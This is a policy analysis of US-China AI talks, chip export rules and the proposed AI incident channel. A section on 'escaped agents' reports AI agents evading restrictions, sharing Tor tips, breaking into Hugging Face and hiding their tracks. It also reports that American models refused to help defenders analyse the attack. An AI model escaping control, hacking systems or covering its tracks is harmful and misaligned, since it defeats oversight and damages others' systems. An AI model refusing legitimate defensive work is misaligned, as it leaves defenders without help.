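The harder problem is that China could back out of a deal after receiving the chips. It could stop sharing test methods or reporting incidents at any time, and the United States could not take the chips back. Washington would do better to release them in instalments, each depending on what China had done since the last. The January rule would have suited this well because it lets officials approve applications one at a time and limit quantities, but they tied approval to the buyers' security procedures rather than to the Chinese government's actions.

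The 25% payment gives the US something in return for the chips, but it conflicts with the other aims. If Nvidia passes the tariff on to its customers, the H200 becomes more expensive relative to Huawei's chips, which would undermine any effort to keep China dependent. The money also does not make up for a smaller lead if the lead is what Washington is worried about.

### Why didn't Beijing take the chips?

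Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then held up the imports. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August 2026, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. The companies wanted large-scale imports, but Beijing was still withholding approval, which AsiaOne attributed to the government's reluctance to depend more on American technology.

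Supporters of the sales had been open about their aim. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea behind selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". But within days of Trump's announcement about the H200, Sacks acknowledged that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

Chinese companies that want Nvidia's chips need permission from a government that would like them to use Huawei's, which the dependence argument overlooks by treating China as one customer. The government can admit enough H200s to relieve the worst shortages and reserve the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. Huawei then keeps its guaranteed customers, so the sales don't slow it down, and China still gets some extra compute. This is close to the worst outcome for Huang's argument, but it also weakens the critics'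 case somewhat, because chips held in a Hong Kong warehouse aren't being used to train models.

I think Beijing's refusal of the H200s was mostly sincere. It had a reason to look unimpressed if it was hoping for Blackwells, but demand for compute in China is growing and Chinese companies are turning customers away, so refusing chips just to bargain would hurt them. That doesn't mean Beijing would turn down better chips, or the machines to make its own. Refusing had also been easier while Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. They could use Blackwells in Malaysia without importing anything, so Beijing faced a less severe trade-off between self-sufficiency and compute.

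If Beijing sincerely wanted to keep the H200 out of its market, the US could never have gained much in the AI talks by offering it. A government will not make a difficult promise about AI safety in exchange for chips it is blocking.

### What did Washington get?

The most measurable return was the tariff, which would come to at most $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales, and less if the chips' declared value at the border was lower than their final price. Nvidia got the rest of the revenue. Trump may also have got a friendlier atmosphere before his visit to Beijing in May 2026, but no published term of that summit depends on the H200.

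AsiaOne describes the arrangement as a special licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, which suggests that China might have promised something privately. If so, the promise was probably not about AI risk. Bessent said in May that he did not know whether the US government was releasing the chips, and an official using them to obtain an AI agreement would have needed to know that.

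The licence conditions include some protection against misuse, such as the checks on remote users. But these are promises by companies to an American agency, and they don't commit the Chinese government to anything. They would also stop giving the United States influence once the companies had all the chips they expected to get.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips it was barred from buying.

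Washington closed the gap in two steps. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that Chinese companies' operations abroad needed licences to receive advanced chips, a requirement that had existed since 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. Many in the industry thought the requirement had lapsed when the Trump administration stopped enforcing Biden's broader AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier. The guidance did not require anyone to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and it did not cover data centres owned by other companies.

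The November rule covers those. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 758 H200s

That is less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, so the rule covers data centres far smaller than those that train frontier models. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several buildings that function as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm says the requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

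Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos and products for users of social media and online shops, are exempt. This is a large and fairly harmless use, but someone will have to check that chips rented for recommendations are not also used to train models. Separately, anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the customer is, because the US government considers the risk of smuggling through those countries unusually high. No licence is needed if the chips are for a company with an American headquarters or parent and the exporter reports the shipment.

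The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Chips already in transit have a separate 30-day grace period. News reports disagree about the timing. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

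The rule is hard to enforce against those existing data centres, because Washington cannot easily repossess a chip in Johor and the penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions". That penalty gives Washington real power over an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia's chips, but much less over one that already has all it needs. Because the rule works through exports, it also does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

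Officials will review applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. The rule thus gives Washington new approvals to grant or withhold, and the deadline for operators falls five weeks after the trade truce expires. But the rule's immediate cause was probably domestic. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang, who had resigned days earlier after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips.

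### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, Huang's interim successor, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and that its forecast included none. She gave no reason, and Nvidia still had permission to sell them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, on "national security dynamics" changing the company's market.

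Jones's remark and the timing suggest that Nvidia stopped because of political pressure in Washington. But the reason may also be commercial, since a company has little reason to add to the hundreds of thousands of chips that buyers cannot import. If Nvidia stopped because of Beijing, Washington has lost nothing it could have bargained with. If it stopped because American officials pressured it, Washington has an informal control that it could relax in return for something, without changing any published rule.

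China's position without a deal got worse in November. Its companies can expect no new H200s for the moment and will find American chips harder to rent abroad. That should make an American offer of compute more valuable to Beijing than it was a year earlier, when Trump made one and asked for a 25% cut. But American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips stored there are already past the point where Washington requires a license. If there really are 600,000 of them, Beijing can relieve much of the new shortage by letting them into the mainland.

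## What have the US-China talks on AI produced?

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have published matching accounts of three agreements on AI risk. The two sides agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that officials should keep discussing AI's risks and benefits, and that the governments should have a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Bessent has described a fourth, broader agreement about AI in military decisions. None of the four is a treaty, and neither government had published rules for the warning channel by mid-November 2026.

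### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

When Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They did not say when the talks would start or who would attend. They also agreed to resume high-level military contact and to cooperate against the fentanyl trade. Two weeks earlier, both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union said that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm.

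The United States and China held one day of talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which had taken six months to arrange. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led a delegation that included officials from several technology and industry agencies. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. But at the UN that year, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology.

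The most specific result of the talks under Biden came in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, along with a vaguer line about developing military AI prudently. The United States, Britain and France had made the same nuclear commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

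The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to analyse satellite images, track submarines or warn of incoming missiles. A president who acted on a mistaken warning from an AI system would still be complying with the statement, because a human would have made the decision.

### From Beijing to New York

The next agreement to talk came in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's fact sheet on the summit covers aircraft, beef, Iran and North Korea but does not mention AI. Bessent did speak about the planned talks, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed his remarks on 19 May, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*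 (2026). The spokesman gave no date for the dialogue.

In July, officials were planning to hold the AI talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first on AI under the Trump administration. They took place in New York on 20 September, in the same meeting as the trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer as the participants. Despite its headline, the article has only one sentence about AI, and the rest is about trade. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the United States proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security.

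Diplomats and security officials handled AI in the Geneva talks, but finance and trade officials took over in New York. That probably sped up the talks, since He and Bessent meet often and can take a proposal directly to their leaders. But neither runs an agency likely to notice a dangerous AI malfunction or commands the forces that might respond to one.

Two days later, Trump set a limit on the talks when he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). After the summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Washington was committed to dialogue but would not let it "drift toward global governance". These positions leave room for a bilateral warning line, but not for the UN-centred arrangement China had asked for in Geneva.

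### The two texts from Washington

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on the evening of 25 September, Washington time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The comparison below also draws on the White House's sentences quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* and on ABC News' account of both statements in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

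| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" a China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
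| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |
| Tariffs | Better treatment for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction | A "US$30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction" |
| Coal | China will import at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | Not listed |
| Rare earths | Work continues on restoring shipments to "appropriate levels" | Not listed |
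| Military crises | Work on crisis communications will speed up | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" |

The sentences about the dialogue and the channel are so similar that the two governments almost certainly negotiated them together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments count the New York meeting as the first. Whether that exchange is due "by" or "in" November, a session in December would be late.

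The coal and rare-earth results are less certain. China's list is short, so leaving them off is not a denial. Still, Washington wanted these promises, and Beijing did not endorse them in the same document.

The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed on a name. When asked about it, a spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This reply suggests that they had not yet agreed. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). China still uses "AI" in its own texts.

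The name could cause confusion in a crisis. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. An official who read "SI incidents" that way might conclude that the channel did not apply to an accident with an ordinary model. The White House uses the term to mean AI in general, and the Chinese text supports that reading, but an operating manual for the channel should define it explicitly.

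### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a model that can operate computers by itself, and the agent escapes from its test environment and starts breaking into Chinese electricity companies. Engineers in China would see an intrusion coming from American addresses. To avoid a crisis, several people would have to act quickly:

1. The company notices what has happened and tells the US government.
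2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. They send a message to a Chinese office that is open, knows the message is genuine and understands it.
4. Chinese officials decide whether to believe it and what to do, which might mean blocking the agent, asking questions or telling the armed forces to hold back.

The fourth step is difficult because a government planning a real attack might also call it an accident. Technical details, such as the addresses the agent was using or the stolen passwords it held, would make the warning more believable because Chinese engineers could check them against their own records. But including these details would also reveal more to China.

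Berkowitz noted that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link opened in 1963 as a pair of teleprinter circuits. Written messages are harder to mishear or mistranslate than spoken ones, and operators sent test messages every hour to make sure the line worked. An AI channel could cheaply copy both the written format and the hourly tests.

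#### Which incidents count?

American descriptions of the channel's scope differ. The New York proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, while the White House fact sheet refers only to "SI incidents", which Stan points out it does not define. In November Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

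A low threshold would produce many trivial messages and reveal much about each country's companies, while a high one would leave officials arguing over whether an incident qualified while it was still happening. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided some of this in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, in which they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The rule depends on an incident's possible consequences, so officials could apply it before they knew the cause. An AI version might cover any incident that the other country could mistake for an attack.

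Limiting the channel to a country's own models would leave a large gap. If criminals in a third country modified a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack American hospitals, the Chinese developer would probably not know. Washington would find out first, and it would need technical help from Beijing rather than a warning. There is no public indication of whether the channel is meant for such requests.

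#### Who answers?

EconoTimes reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel. If Bessent's department ran the American end, it would need night staff who could quickly reach the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the AI companies. The planned memorandum between the two militaries adds a complication, because either line might be appropriate if an AI system interfered with a warship. It would be unwise to leave officials to choose between them during an incident.

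An emergency channel also depends on companies telling their own government about incidents quickly. California's 2025 law on frontier models, as passed, gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the state learned of an escaped agent only after two weeks, the report would be of little use to such a channel.

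Even a well-staffed hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. American officials have complained for years that China treats such calls as a favour it can withhold when relations are bad. A written commitment to acknowledge every alert within a set time, regardless of the state of relations, would be more useful than a new hotline.

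#### What happens after an alert?

The published texts do not specify what the government receiving an alert must do. It could acknowledge the message, but it might also demand that the other country shut the system down, or use the admission to justify sanctions. A government that expected to be punished for every warning would send few. The two countries could promise not to treat an alert as an admission of legal responsibility, which would be a small concession for either. They would also have to decide whether the receiving government could warn its companies, its allies or the public. Secrecy would make it easier for the sender to be frank, but it would also prevent power companies, for example, from defending themselves against the threat.

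### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for wider cooperation in trade and technology, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and practices for keeping human judgment in command. The September texts commit the two governments only to exchanging views on risks and benefits, so both items are American expectations of what the exchange will include.

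Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which he called one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two slightly different ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

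A rule covering every military decision might require a person to approve each shot from the warship guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, even though a sailor may be too slow to do it. That would be stricter than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A rule covering only the launch of major operations would change very little, since it is hard to imagine either president or his generals leaving that decision to a machine. The leaders more likely meant the narrower rule, if only because they could have agreed to it quickly.

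Even so, the reported understanding would extend the Lima commitment to human control from nuclear weapons to conventional war. Both governments published the Lima commitment, whereas the details of this one come from a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Bessent. Xi's call in Shenzhen for coordination to keep AI under human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but it is a general principle and does not confirm a military agreement. Until Beijing confirms the terms, it is safer to call this an understanding that only the US has reported.

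#### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There seems to be no public record of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. It may have taken place quietly, as working-level talks often do, or the two governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, and ifeng reported that American officials would make AI a focus of their talks there. If the summit was the exchange, it would have left little time to define an incident or compare testing methods, because the meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and several other subjects.

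### Where the results stand on the ladder

The table sorts the results by the five levels of cooperation, from talking to limiting development.

| Result | Level | Who reports it | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023: agreement to hold talks | Talking | Both | The Geneva meeting |
| Geneva, May 2024: first official talks | Talking | Both | No second round under Biden |
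| Lima, November 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Barring a use | Both | No announced means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026: agreement to hold a dialogue | Talking | China's foreign ministry and Bessent | The New York talks |
| Washington, September 2026: AI dialogue | Talking | Both | Unclear whether it met separately in November |
| Washington, September 2026: incident channel | Warning | Both | No published rules by mid-November |
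| Exchange of testing practices | Sharing test methods | Bessent, as an expectation | No public sign that it has begun |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans involved in major military decisions | Barring a use | Bessent | Exact wording unknown |

Nothing from the US-China talks on AI has reached the top level. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

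The incident channel is lower on the ladder than the two promises about military decisions, but it would require more from both governments. It is also the most useful result, provided the two sides agree on how it works before they need it.

### Did trade depend on AI?

The leaders reached many trade agreements at the same summits. In Beijing in May, besides the Chinese purchases and the assurances on rare earths, they chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and China resumed imports of poultry from American states free of bird flu. In Washington, they extended the truce, planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and agreed on coal purchases. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) nevertheless described the Washington summit as short on breakthroughs.

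No published text from these summits makes a trade result depend on an AI result, or vice versa. The White House's May fact sheet does not mention AI. China's September list has trade as its fifth item and AI as its seventh, and neither item refers to the other. The White House sentences that set up the dialogue and the incident channel contain no trade conditions.

Events in November are also evidence, though not conclusive, against a hidden link between cooperation on AI and trade or chips. American officials had said before the trip that the leaders would announce no agreements from the Board of Trade, which had met for the first time by video on 13 November, according to Ng. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips days before the summit. If China had made cooperation on AI depend on progress in trade or on access to chips, this would have been an obvious time to hold back. Yet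 by Bessent's account, Xi agreed to the military understanding. The understanding may have required so little of China that there was nothing to hold back, in which case the episode is weaker evidence of how China would treat a more demanding request.

### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most of the known agenda concerns trade. AsiaOne reported that the leaders still have to complete the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the truce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said the two sides might start with a relatively easy subject such as farm goods, since AI and chip controls are much more contentious.

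The G20 as a whole is unlikely to do much about AI risk, because Washington has asked it not to govern the technology. The two leaders' own meeting is more likely to produce a result. They still have some modest parts of their announced AI work to finish, such as naming the offices that will run the incident channel, agreeing on a first definition of an incident and setting a date for a test message. China could also publish its own version of the military understanding, which would show whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.

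## Is China talking about AI because the United States is ahead?

The American lead probably plays some part in China's willingness to talk about AI, but it explains little about when China has talked or what it has agreed to. The United States was ahead the whole time, while the talks began, lapsed and resumed. The timing of the talks fits the state of the wider US-China relationship better. There is also little sign so far that the lead has made China give anything up.

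### What Bessent claimed

Bessent has said at least twice that China is discussing AI because the United States is ahead. On 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit, he told CNBC that keeping the US lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead, The Daily Signal reported. He did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were in front. On 23 June, at the Economic Club of New York, he said that the Chinese "are willing to have a discussion on AI" because "we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". In the same remarks, according to Seth, he said the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead, which he ranked above safety or lost jobs.

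The United States is ahead of China by months in AI models and by years in chips. Chinese leaders surely know about the chip gap, since they are spending heavily to catch up, but they can only guess at the models American companies have not released. The disagreement is over whether the American lead is why China is talking about AI.

Bessent's claim that the talks depend on the American lead could mean that the lead makes the United States able to talk, or that it gives China a reason to. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three researchers at the university's centre for AI governance, takes him to mean the first, and therefore that raising the subject was no sign of weakness. That argument would be useful against critics in Washington who dislike talking to China at all, but a lead that makes Americans comfortable with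 talks gives them no leverage over Beijing. Bessent's remark in May, that there would be no talks if China led, is consistent with both readings. His June remark is plainly about Chinese motives, so the second reading is the one to test.

### What to expect if each explanation is right

China might talk about AI for at least four reasons other than the US lead. It may fear dangers that threaten both countries, want relief from chip controls, be pursuing its own plans for governing AI worldwide, or be getting on better with Washington.

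| Reason for talking | When China would talk | What it would ask for | What it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is behind (Bessent) | When the gap is wide or growing | Limits on the strongest models, or information about them | American terms, including some it dislikes |
| Shared dangers | After alarming incidents or new capabilities, whoever is ahead | Prompt warnings and technical details | Measures that help both countries, even during a quarrel |
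| Chip relief | When relief looks possible | Looser export controls | Safety measures in return for chips, but little without them |
| Plans for world governance | Steadily, and with many countries | A central role for the United Nations, equal status, technology for poorer countries | Broad principles, but not Washington's rules |
| Better relations | Around summits, not during crises | Respect and a smooth meeting | Cheap measures that the leaders can announce |

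These reasons can all apply at once, and different Chinese officials may have different ones. But the reasons differ enough that the history of the talks should support some more than others.

### When has China talked?

The two governments held talks on AI in 2024, held none in 2025, and resumed them in 2026. The United States was ahead in all three years, so its lead cannot by itself explain why talks took place in some years and not in others. No one can check Bessent's prediction that China would stop talking if it took the lead, because China has never had the lead.

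The size of the American lead has changed, which allows a weak test of whether it makes China willing to talk. Stanford University's AI Index compares the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The American lead was about 9.3% in January 2024, a few months before the Geneva talks, and 1.7% by February 2025. According to Fudan University, it was 2.7% in March 2026, two months before the Beijing summit. The lull in talks therefore came when the lead was smallest, as Bessent might expect. But the rise from 1.7% to 2.7% is tiny, and Beijing may not have been the side that lost interest. The Fudan researchers date the standstill to Trump's return to office, after which the planned second round never reached the agenda.

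The talks have followed the state of relations between the two governments more closely than the US lead in AI. China often breaks off talks in protest, even on subjects where it has much to lose. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military meetings. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. AI talks have also depended on the mood between the two countries. In November 2023, at a summit meant to repair the relationship, Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. In 2025 there was a tariff war and no AI dialogue until the truce at Busan that October, when the two sides named AI as a promising area for cooperation, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

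In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also presents the dialogue as part of the wider relationship between the two countries. He calls it integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase Beijing has used for that relationship since May.

Good relations alone are not enough to produce AI talks, however. Relations were calm enough for Biden and Xi to meet in Lima in late 2024, but the two countries held no second round of AI talks that year. A thaw also does not explain why the leaders chose AI over other topics they could have put in a communiqué.

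The nuclear talks also count against any general rule that a country that is behind will want to negotiate. In 2020, the United States had more than ten times as many warheads as China and was pressing it to join arms-control talks with Russia. China refused and gave this gap as its reason. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level.

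### The escaped agents

In 2026, the dangers AI poses to both countries became much less hypothetical. That spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents turned a defunct German software wiki into a message board. They posted about 18,000 times, exchanging ways around their restrictions and notes on using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes this episode and a more serious one in July, when nearly 700 of the company's agents together broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, and then covered their tracks.

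OpenAI was testing the models when they escaped. It disclosed the breach on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). On 26 August it published the findings of its investigation, and two independent research firms released technical reports the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

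When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the data from the attack, leading American models refused because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff turned to Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, as Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, published by the state-run Global Times. Chinese experts quoted in the article concluded that barriers to technology do nothing about global risks. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that American safeguards had blocked his team.

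Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months before the breach, so the breach did not cause China to join the talks. On the day OpenAI made its disclosure, Reuters reported the plan for September talks, according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). The breach may well have influenced the content of the talks, since the incident channel followed in September. But the United States proposed the channel, so it is better evidence of fear in Washington than in Beijing.

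Evidence that China fears AI's risks has to come from what it does at home. In April 2025, at the height of the tariff war and with no American talks in prospect, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing has since issued an AI safety framework warning that the technology's progress may begin to accelerate itself. China is unlikely to have done all this merely to please American negotiators.

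Still, the dangers both countries face are hard to separate from those they pose to each other. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments in the spring by exposing serious weaknesses in widely used software, and the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix the weaknesses in their systems. Chinese officials had reason to worry that a criminal group might get hold of such a model, which would be a shared danger, and that the US government might use it against China, which would be a danger created by the American lead. Khalid cites a report from June that the National Security Agency was preparing Mythos for offensive cyber operations. China may have used AI in similar operations, since Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it suspected of links to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

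The official agenda covered criminals and mostly left out spies. Bessent said in May that the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and the Fudan researchers noted that this gave the two governments a threat they could both admit to. If China's main worry were American military AI, it would probably press for limits on what governments do with the technology. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen could be a sign that it did, but he did not say which side had asked for it.

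The July breach supports Bessent in one sense. American companies build the most capable models, so the worst accidents are likely to start with them, and a Chinese official who wants to hear about the next one has to talk to Washington. The American lead therefore gives China a reason to attend the talks. But the United States would also have to make most of the awkward disclosures. An incident channel that mainly carries American warnings to Beijing benefits China, so China would not be making a concession by agreeing to it.

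### China's plans for governing AI

China was campaigning for international rules on AI before it agreed to discuss them with the United States. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls and four weeks before he met Biden at Woodside. It called for keeping AI under human control, giving all countries an equal right to develop it, and considering a new institution under the United Nations. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a standard Chinese term for actions such as export controls.

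China's campaign continued after its talks with the United States lapsed. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance, covering safety testing, technical standards and help for poorer countries in getting computing power, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organisation for AI. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own plan for winning the AI race, which aimed, among other things, to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

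On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. The organisation is based in Shanghai, and its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The next day, Xi presented it as a response to the demands of the Global South. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

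No major Western democracy joined the organisation (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China still gains from it, because the members can repeat China's arguments elsewhere. In September Pakistan told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Beijing has been saying much the same about American chip controls since 2023.

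None of the other founding members is ahead of China in AI. France was not ahead either when it issued a joint declaration on AI governance with China in May 2024, eight days before the Geneva talks between China and the United States. China is evidently willing to discuss AI with countries that are not ahead of it, so Bessent's claim can apply at most to its talks with Washington.

But those talks fit awkwardly with China's campaign. Guterres said in Shanghai that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI, and the talks involve only two. A reporter asked Guo in September whether a bilateral dialogue, which looked closer to the American approach, meant China had changed its position. He replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was willing to keep up exchanges with the United States alongside it, according to Global Times' *China always participates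 in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

The bilateral dialogue gives Beijing status as an equal of the United States in AI. Guo described the two countries as "two leading AI powers", which puts them on the same level. The Fudan researchers went further and read Bessent's remarks as the first public American admission that China had become a peer in AI. If Chinese leaders see it that way, they want the meeting itself, and Washington makes a concession by attending.

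Bessent's account looks even odder given that Xi, more than Trump, is publicly asking for AI governance. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and spoke of keeping AI under human control. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Xi urged the Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on the technology.

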